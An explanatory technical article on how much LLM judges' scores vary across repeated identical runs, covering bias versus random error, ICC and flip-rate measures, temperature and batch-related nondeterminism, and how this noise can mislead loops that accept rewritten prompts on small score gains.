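# Score variance of LLM judges across repeated runs and its effect on accept-or-reject decisions

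## How a judge's score decides whether a rewritten rule is kept

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to grade answers to open-ended questions, to rank models on public leaderboards, and to decide whether a change to an AI system has made it better. Often the change is to a *rule*, which here means any text that steers the system, such as a single instruction, a clause in a document of principles, or a whole system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts). An automated loop can write a new version of a rule, collect judge scores under both versions, and keep the new one if its average score is higher. But the same judge can give the same answer a different score on a second run, so the new rule may get a higher average even if it is no better than the old one.

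### Why a model does the grading

Many tasks need no judge, such as school arithmetic, where a short program can compare the final number with an answer key. A legal opinion has no key, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, correlate poorly with human judgments. Metrics that compare meaning numerically also fail in law, where an answer can cover the right content and still contain faulty reasoning. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a loop that tests dozens of rewrites would need them at every step. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) catalogues eleven ways evaluation failed in loops running on contracts and code, but still calls judges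 "the only scalable option for semantic evaluation".

Using LLMs as judges took hold in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and reported that GPT-4's judgments agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) credits that result with making the method popular. G-Eval, also from 2023, had GPT-4 reason step by step and then fill in a form, and many judge prompts still follow that pattern.

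### Pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts

A *pointwise score* is a number that the judge gives to one output on its own, such as 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A *pairwise verdict* is the judge's choice of the better of two outputs, or a tie. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats both as random draws from a distribution of possible results, even when the question, the answers, the judge's prompt and all its settings are fixed. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts are common in collecting preferences for training, while pointwise scores suit work where a grade has to mean something by itself, such as marking against a rubric or giving feedback to students.

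Pointwise scores and pairwise choices distort small differences in opposite directions. Pointwise scores hide them by producing ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of response pairs tied. When asked to choose between two answers instead, the judge almost always picked one, and its choices recovered information that the ties had hidden.

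Pairwise verdicts can also make a difference look firmer than it is. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times in each format (pairwise and pointwise). On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers' pointwise scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge scored one side reliably higher across the whole set, yet both still named winners when the prompt asked for one. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so ordinary comparisons should be less ambiguous, but two versions of one rule also tend to produce similar answers.

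### One round of the loop

Elganayni and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on LEXam, a collection of 2,841 open questions from Swiss law exams. Their rule was the prompt containing a model's instructions for answering an exam question. The current version is the *incumbent*, and a proposed replacement is a *candidate*.

To produce a candidate, the loop generated four answers to each of 60 questions and looked for answers that scored below the level of the original prompt. A model described what had gone wrong in them and edited the prompt to fix it. The loop then used the edited prompt to generate four answers to each of 240 other questions, and the judge scored all 960 answers between 0 and 1. Those 240 questions are the *selection set*, the items whose scores decide whether a candidate is kept. The prompt with the highest mean score went on to the next round, and the original prompt's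 score was the bar for acceptance. After six rounds, the final prompts scored 2.79 to 6.74 percentage points above the original on 2,541 questions not used in the rewriting, as scored by the same judge that had guided it. So a judge-scored loop can find improvements well above the noise, at least with a selection set this large and a starting prompt written for human students.

The decision at the end of a round is a subtraction. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the measured gain of a candidate as

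$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,r(c', x_i) - r(c, x_i)\,\right]$$

where $c$ is the incumbent, $c'$ the candidate, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the items of the selection set, and $r$ the score of the output on an item. In their experiments $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; with a judge, $r$ is the pointwise score. The hat marks an estimate. The true gain $\Delta$ is the average difference over all the items the system could meet, and nobody observes it directly.

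Most loops keep the candidate whenever $\hat{\Delta}$ is above zero, a policy known as *greedy acceptance*. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes it as near-universal. Wahi's loop ran several mechanical checks and a second model's review before the measurement, but then kept any patch whose pass rate was at least as high as before.

This formula uses the same items for both rules, which makes a difference in their scores stronger evidence that one rule is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students taking an exam. If one scores 50% this year and the other scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap.

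In an invented example, a company's support assistant follows the rule "Answer the customer's question politely and completely." A rewriting model proposes adding "Begin by restating the problem in one sentence." The selection set holds 30 customer conversations. The assistant writes one reply to each conversation under the current rule and one under the new rule, and the judge scores each of the 60 replies once, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. The mean score is 8.10 under the current rule and 8.30 under the new one, so a greedy loop adopts the new rule. The total scores are 243 and 249, a difference of six points across 30 conversations.

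### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

If the new rule is no better, two kinds of error could have produced those six points. *Bias* shifts the score in the same direction whenever the circumstances are the same. *Random error* varies from run to run, with no consistent direction. Repeated runs reveal random error because the scores scatter, but they can miss bias because a biased judge can return the same wrong score every time.

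Some bias does no harm here. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, two judges scored the same outputs for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-Large-3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823, and the gap persisted across samples. A loop that used either judge for both rules would not notice. If the judge in the support example gives every reply half a point too much, both means are half a point too high and the gain is still 0.20. (Switching judges between the incumbent's run and the candidate's would, of course, put the whole gap into the measured gain.)

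The cancellation works only if the judge is equally lenient towards both sets of replies. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's leniency as a constant, a convenient approximation that doesn't fully fit the paper's own data. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the same five then judged all the answers from 1 to 10. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, Gemini's answers scored 2.72 points above those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. With Llama 3.3 70B as judge the gap was 0.59, and with Qwen itself as judge it was zero. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the gap between two models, so these judges must differ in something besides overall leniency. Two versions of one rule differ much less than Gemini and Qwen do, so the distortion should be smaller, but the gain at stake is also smaller.

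Judges often give high scores because of surface features of the output. Wahi reports a backend service that allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, a fault that eventually crashes the program. The judge praised the conventional naming and gave robustness 4 out of 5, while the human expert gave it 1. A rewritten rule that makes outputs tidier could raise their scores from such a judge without making them work better.

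Length is the best-studied case, and its effect varies between judges. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) clearly favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) to the same content in plain prose.

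Newer judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better answer of each pair and asked seven LLM judges to choose. To account for chance, they also sent every original prompt twice and counted only the verdict changes beyond those that repetition alone produced. All five 2026 models switched their verdict against the padded answer often enough to count as biased, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding.

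The two length experiments show that whether padding helps or hurts a reply depends on the judge. Both used pairwise verdicts, so they do not measure how many points padding is worth on a ten-point scale. The new rule in the support example adds a sentence to every reply. One judge might score the replies higher for that and another lower, and scoring more conversations would not remove the effect.

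### Standard deviation and standard error

Random error calls for a measure of scatter. The *standard deviation* of a set of numbers is, roughly, how far a typical one lies from their mean. The *standard error* is the same idea applied to the mean itself: how far it would typically land from its long-run value if someone repeated the whole measurement with fresh draws. For $n$ independent items,

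$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so four times as many items halve the standard error.

Wang gives an example in which the models' answers have no randomness. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that A answers correctly, A's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ questions. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily have changed A's total by more than the two-question gap between the models.

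When the judge scores both rules on the same items, the relevant standard deviation is that of the item-by-item differences, which can't be calculated from the two means. In the support example, the mean rose from 8.10 to 8.30, a total gain of six points across 30 replies. Six replies may have gained a point while 24 stayed level, or 18 may have gained a point while 12 lost one. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.40 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. A log that records only the two means therefore lacks the standard deviation needed to interpret the gain.

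### Where the random error comes from

Chance affects the measured gain in three ways. The first is through which conversations are sampled. Another 30 conversations from the same customers would contain different problems, and restating the problem may help with a confused billing complaint but annoy someone who wants opening hours. Testing both rules on the same conversations removes differences in difficulty that affect both equally, but not differences in how much the new rule helps.

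The second source of variation is the assistant's output. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the assistant would write a different reply to the same conversation on a second attempt, and the reply the judge saw may be better or worse than usual. Wang calls variation from the choice of questions data noise and variation from the randomness of the answers prediction noise, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger when both models are compared on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise.

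The third source of variation is *judge noise*: the judge may give a different score when it is sent the same prompt again, with the same conversation and reply. A loop that uses a judge has this noise in addition to the first two sources, but tasks with an answer key do not. Hu and Tang scored answers against a key, as did ZayxShawn, so any mistakes their loops made in accepting rewrites came from the first two sources alone.

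Zhu and colleagues put all of this into one equation for a single score:

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean for the system under test, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of item $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is the chance variation in output $j$ on that item, $\gamma_\ell$ is the constant leniency of judge $\ell$, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is the residual. Comparing two rules under the same judge cancels $\gamma_\ell$ but not $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$. The residual combines judge noise with any tendency of a judge to favour particular items or outputs, such as long ones, and one score per reply is not enough to separate them.

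The support example has one reply per conversation under each rule and one score per reply, so all three sources of variation affect the 0.20 rise. If the new rule were actually no better than the old one, how often would a measurement like this still show a rise of 0.20 or more?

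## Measuring how much a judge disagrees with itself

To answer that, a developer has to know how large each source of variation is. Judge noise is the easiest of the three to isolate, because the developer can measure it without collecting new conversations or replies. The developer sends the judge the same requests several times and checks how much the scores vary.

### Repeating the same request

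The judge has to score the same replies under the same conditions in every run. The developer saves the assistant's replies once and reuses them, since fresh replies would mix the assistant's variation into the judge's. The judge's prompt stays identical, character for character, and the model version and settings don't change either, especially the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For pairwise verdicts, the order of the two answers stays fixed too. The judge then scores every saved reply several times in separate calls, and the developer keeps all the individual scores.

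Caching can make a judge look more consistent than it is, because some providers store the response to a request and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched caching off for their repeat runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, took no precaution against it and therefore calls the measured rates a lower bound.

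Unreadable output is another problem. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, a program couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses because they were cut off at the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated these failures. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, also traced some miscalculated scores to incorrectly formatted responses. A script that records a failed call as a zero or a tie adds variation that didn't come from the judge, so failed calls need their own label.

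### The within-item standard deviation and the ICC

Suppose the judge scores four of the support assistant's saved replies five times each. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 | 0.30 |

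The variance in the last column is the square of the standard deviation. For reply 3, the scores differ from their mean of 7 by 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) gives 0.50. The size of the judge noise, $s_w$, is the square root of the average variance. With $n$ replies, $R$ runs and $x_{ir}$ for the score of reply $i$ in run $r$,

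$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(x_{ir}-\bar{x}_i\right)^2, \qquad s_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}$$

The four variances average 0.25, so $s_w$ is 0.50 points. The replies were the same in every run, but the mean of their four scores was 8.25 in the first run and 7.75 in the fourth. A mean over 30 replies would vary less between runs.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares this noise with the differences between the replies. It is the share of the score variance that comes from the replies themselves:

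$$\text{ICC} = \frac{s_b^2}{s_b^2 + s_w^2}$$

Here $s_b^2$ is the variance between replies. The four means (8.0, 8.8, 7.0 and 8.6) have a variance of 0.653, but $s_w^2/R = 0.05$ of that is judge noise, because each mean averages only five scores. Subtracting it gives $s_b^2 = 0.603$, so the ICC is 0.603 / 0.853, or 0.71. About 71% of the variance in single scores comes from differences between replies, and the remaining 29% is judge noise.

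The ICC depends on the choice of replies as much as on the judge. With $s_w$ at 0.50, the ICC would be 0.94 for replies whose true quality had a standard deviation of 2 points, but 0.26 if that standard deviation were 0.3 points. So an ICC from a benchmark with very good and very bad answers is a poor guide to how well a judge can separate two versions of one rule. $s_w$ is more useful for that purpose because it is in points, like the gain.

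Estimating $s_w$ takes few repeats per reply, because every reply contributes to the estimate. If the noise is roughly normal, scoring $n$ replies $R$ times each gives $s_w$ a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2n(R-1)}$, or about 6% for thirty replies scored five times each. Real judge noise is often concentrated in a few replies whose scores vary a lot, while most replies' scores never change, so the true uncertainty is larger.

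### The flip rate and Krippendorff's alpha

A verdict such as "the second answer is better" has no standard deviation. Yagubyan measures its stability by the *flip rate*, the share of repeated verdicts on an item that differ from that item's most common verdict:

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{R}$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the three possible verdicts over $R$ runs. In another invented set, a judge compares the replies under the old and new rules ten times for each of four conversations.

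| Conversation | New rule better | Old rule better | Tie | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 40% |

The mean flip rate is 20%. With three possible verdicts, the rate for one item can't exceed 67%, and a judge choosing at random between two answers would have a rate near 50%.

Some papers define flip rate differently. Ayyagari's is the share of *pairs of runs* that disagree. In conversation 2, one verdict differs from the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 20% instead of 10%. The rate for the whole table is 33% instead of 20%. Published flip rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

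Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement between runs. Expected disagreement is how much the runs would disagree if the same verdicts were assigned to items at random, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. Like the ICC, alpha falls when the items are more alike, even if the judge is no noisier.

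### Fifty repeats of 29 comparisons

Yagubyan repeated each request 50 times, while most earlier studies used at most five repeats. The 29 pairs of answers covered ten task categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics, and each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, ran at the default temperature of 1. Each judge gave 50 verdicts on every pair and 50 scores for every answer, for a total of 8,700 calls.

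The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of tasks produced most of the flips. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks (28%) had a flip rate above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task where its most common verdict, a tie, came up in 22 of 50 runs. Both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge and roleplay tasks. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on ethics tasks, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 27%. On coding tasks, GPT-4o-mini averaged 39% and GPT-4.1-mini 22%.

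Yagubyan's task-by-task rates imply that two runs of the same judge would disagree on at least 18% of tasks, for either judge. Yagubyan takes the 13.6% flip rate to mean that one in seven evaluations would change on a second run, which is somewhat too low. The flip rate counts departures from the most common verdict, and when two runs are compared, either one can depart from it.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had nearly identical flip rates, but the ICCs of their pointwise scores differed clearly, at 0.58 and 0.77 respectively. Yagubyan puts $s_w$ at about 0.60 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. This margin is more than three times the average gaps between the two answers, which were 0.19 and 0.36 points, so one score per answer could not have shown which was better.

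With only 29 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate is wide, from 7.7% to 19.4%. More repeats would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the set. The deliberately close pairs also raise the flip rate. They may also lower the ICC, since both models' answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for scores to differ.

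Answer order is a more serious problem. Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials, which is sensible for a comparison but means that the flip rate includes order effects. A judge that always picked the first answer would show a flip rate near 50% without any randomness. GPT-4o-mini favoured "answer A" on 72% of tasks, but the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The 72% could therefore reflect a preference for the first position, for its own writing, or for both.

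The noise figures are also inconsistent. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in the two judges' pooled pointwise scores to noise. The two ICCs imply 42% for one judge and 23% for the other, and a pooled figure should fall between them. The pooled calculation may have counted steady differences between the judges, or between the two answers to a task, as noise. If the $s_w$ of 0.60 comes from the same calculation, it is also too high. The appendix also lists more tasks with no flips (11 and 14) than the main results do (8 and 10). These problems don't overturn the finding that close comparisons flip often, but 0.60 is a rough figure for two small models from one company and should not be assumed for other judges.

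### Other judges and other criteria

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found even less stability in open-weight judges. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, alpha was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for DeepSeek and 0.563 for Qwen. Qwen was the most consistent of the three, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. At least two of the three pairs of runs disagree whenever the verdicts are not unanimous, so two Qwen runs differed, on average, on about 26% of cases or more. Human raters of the same conversations had an alpha of 0.478 with one another, though that measures disagreement between people, not how consistently one person judges.

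The judges were more consistent on simpler questions. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked the same models whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, yes or no, alpha rose to 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788. They also had the judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unstable on fluency. Part of that instability may come from how alpha is calculated. It measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of ratings, which is small if nearly every summary is fluent.

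Lau studied pointwise scores in a setting closer to the support example. The questions came from real users of a company chatbot, and five models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Completeness scores varied most from run to run, and relevance scores generally varied least. The averages don't show some extreme cases. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but a few answers got 0 on some runs and 1 on others.

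Completeness may be harder to score because Lau's prompt did not make clear what the term meant. One answer explained why the chatbot could not supply a diagram the user had requested. Gemini rated the answer fully complete because it explained the limitation, while a GPT-4 model gave it 0.5 because it suggested no alternative. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google, in its guidance on auditing judges, treats large swings between runs as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, which fits this case. Lau reports standard deviations only in charts, and the company's data are private, so nobody can calculate $s_w$ from the results or check them.

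Some judges vary much less between runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0, and 94% of the scores were identical, with an ICC of 0.977. But in Lau's study, Haiku was one of the less stable models on completeness. The task evidently matters a lot, so a developer can't tell how noisy a judge will be from the model's name.

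A judge can also change many individual scores while its average hardly moves. In *ListQA* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got different scores across the five runs, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes mostly cancelled because there were so many questions. By the square-root rule, the average over a selection set of 30 questions would swing about 17 times as much. *MÖVE* falls between these two sizes, with 200 items per task and ten runs of GPT-4o Mini. Its 95% confidence intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking.

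### Judges released in 2026

Most of these judges are at least a year old. Norman and colleagues ran the broadest test of newer ones, evaluating 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 16 of the 21, they repeated pairwise comparisons three to five times at temperature 0. Alpha averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 and 0.978. These values are far above Haldar and Hockenmaier's, but the lower temperature accounts for some of the difference. Norman and colleagues also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

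Ayyagari compared four judges over ten runs at temperature 0, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 real user prompts, two runs of Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 3.6% of comparisons. The rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But in a pilot study on 80 of the same prompts, Haiku's rate was 2.9%, about twenty times higher. In the pilot, the judges compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and its lighter version, Flash-Lite, whereas in the full study they compared answers from ten newer models with those from an early version of GPT-4. The answers in the full study probably differed more in quality, which would make them easier to judge, but the output format also changed between the two studies, so the cause isn't certain. If the easier comparisons were the cause, a rate measured on them could badly underestimate how often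 a judge changes its verdict when comparing two versions of a rule.

The only measurement for a slightly later model is accidental. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the researchers had to resend many of their requests. The new responses changed 7 of 1,152 item scores for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 1% at most. The call format had mostly changed in between, so this was not a clean repeat.

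These results suggest that recent judges are more consistent across repeated runs than the small models in Yagubyan's study, at least at low temperature. No published study appears to report $s_w$ for a frontier judge released in 2026, so a developer who uses one for pointwise scores has to measure its $s_w$.

### A steady judge can still be wrong

Repeated runs can miss large biases. In Norman and colleagues' data, Qwen 3 8B (alpha 0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (alpha 0.988) were among the most repeatable judges and were also the two most biased by position. Each pair was presented in both orders, so a fair judge should favour each position half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini's was 12.5. A judge that gave every reply an 8 would have an $s_w$ of zero but could never detect a better rule.

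Lau argues that a consistently wrong judge is still reliable in a sense, because users who know it is wrong can disregard it, while an inconsistent judge leaves them unsure whether to trust it. This argument holds only if someone has found out that the judge is wrong, which requires comparing its scores with something else, such as human ratings, which Lau's study did not have.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared how consistently LLM judges score with how well their scores match people's. Nine people and two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times. Llama gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers and Qwen to 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none). On average, Llama's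 scores were also 23 points too high and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

A constant excess would cancel in a comparison of two rules, but the weak correlation would still be a problem, because it means the judge often scored the poorer of two answers higher and would usually do so again on the next run. Llama, the steadier of the two judges, had the lower correlation. The size of the gap may not carry over to stronger judges, since the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The human raters also agreed unusually closely (average correlation 0.967).

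Tiwari's data also show that a judge can look stable on average and still make large jumps. Llama's standard deviation per answer averaged 0.28 points out of 100, but only eight of the 300 answers varied at all. Those eight must have had standard deviations averaging about 10 points, roughly what results when two of three scores match and the third differs by 22 points. Because $s_w$ averages the squared standard deviations, it gives such jumps more weight, and for this judge it is at least 2 points.

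## Why identical requests get different scores

In Tiwari's study, Llama's scores mostly stayed the same and occasionally jumped, whereas ordinary measurement noise would shift every score a little. This pattern makes more sense given that a language model writes a number as text, the same way it writes any other word.

### From token probabilities to a score

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A score such as 8 is normally a single token. At each position the model computes a number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token. That token joins the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

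$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the judge has read one of the support assistant's replies and is about to write the score. The probabilities in the first row are invented, and the other rows are calculated with the formula.

| Temperature | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Chance of 9 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 8.25 | 0.62 |
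| 0.5 | 2% | 70% | 28% | 8.26 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.00 | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which favours the most probable token. The calculation divides by the temperature, so programs treat a temperature of 0 as an instruction to pick the most probable token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*.

Greedy decoding removes the scatter but also discards information. If a better reply shifted the chances of a 7, 8 or 9 to 5%, 50% and 45%, the mean score at temperature 1 would rise from 8.25 to 8.40, but the greedy score would stay at 8. A slightly larger shift that made 9 more likely than 8 would raise the greedy score by a full point. Greedy decoding therefore replaces some of the random error with rounding error, which repeats on every run.

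Many judges write out their reasoning before the score, and each token of that reasoning is sampled at random, just as the score is. A judge that has just called a reply "thorough" will probably have a higher chance of giving it a 9 than one that has just called it "wordy". The final score therefore varies because of the random choices in the reasoning as well as the random choice of the score itself.

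### What lowering the temperature achieves

Temperature can have a large effect on how much pointwise scores vary. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of each response's scores averaged 1.01 points at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The rank correlation between the judge's mean scores and the responses' intended levels stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. But the responses came from three widely spaced levels of sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeable behaviour), so the steady correlation is little evidence about close calls.

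Yagubyan had each judge repeat the 29 pairwise comparisons ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. All of GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from seven tasks, so the flip rates for those tasks must have averaged about 33%. The rate for one task reached 50%.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but some may come from position bias if the ablation kept the main experiment's shuffling of answer order. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, because ten runs tend to give a lower flip rate than fifty. For a judge that picks between two answers at random with equal probability, the expected rate is about 38% over ten runs and 44% over fifty.

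Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a judge's scores more consistent. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges on short descriptions of code changes. Three open-weight judges that the researchers ran on their own servers became less consistent as the temperature rose. GPT-4, which they used through OpenAI's API, varied about equally at every temperature, though it was most consistent at 0.25.

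### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

At temperature 0, token choice is not random, so any remaining variation must come from the logits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this variation to rounding.

Computers store most of a language model's numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In one test, summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

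Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model generates text, a graphics chip adds numbers in a fixed order as long as the workload is the same. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, and every result was identical to the last bit. This contradicts a popular explanation for differing scores, which is that the chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times and add their results in whatever order they arrive.

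A shared server groups requests from different users into a *batch* and processes them together, and the batch size usually varies with the workload. When the batch is large, each processor can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some processors would be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several of them and combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The judge's logits can therefore shift slightly depending on how many other requests the server is handling, even though the text of those requests isn't part of the judge's input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team that develops the serving software SGLang, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause.

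These shifts are tiny and usually change nothing because the leading token is well ahead, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that, at temperature 0, some judges changed their votes on which of two responses was safer. The paper suggests that this may not be a fault, since a judge whose vote changes after such a small disturbance rates the two responses about equally.

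A judge that reasons before scoring may write hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie at any of them can send the text in a new direction. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same models twice on the same prompts with greedy decoding. At most one response in 100 was identical across the two runs. The others typically matched for the first 390 to 522 characters, roughly 65 to 90 words, and then diverged. Those were answers to users, but a judge generates its reasoning by the same process. If the reasoning diverges after the second sentence, the two scores can be far apart even if neither run had a near-tie at the score itself.

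To make identical requests produce identical outputs, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order at any batch size. Engineers call such routines *batch-invariant*. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (zhu-weijie, 2025) reports that in the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard routines and one with the batch-invariant routines. The batch-invariant routines are slower. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cites a task that took 42 seconds instead of 26.

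### Judges whose temperature nobody set

Some evaluation software doesn't set the judge's temperature. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, an open-source program in which an LLM judge marks a system's safety answers as pass or fail. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices), so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on items near the pass mark reached about 50%. That is close to an even split between pass and fail, whether disagreement is measured by departures from the most common verdict or by pairs of runs that differ, so a single run gives almost no information about such an item.

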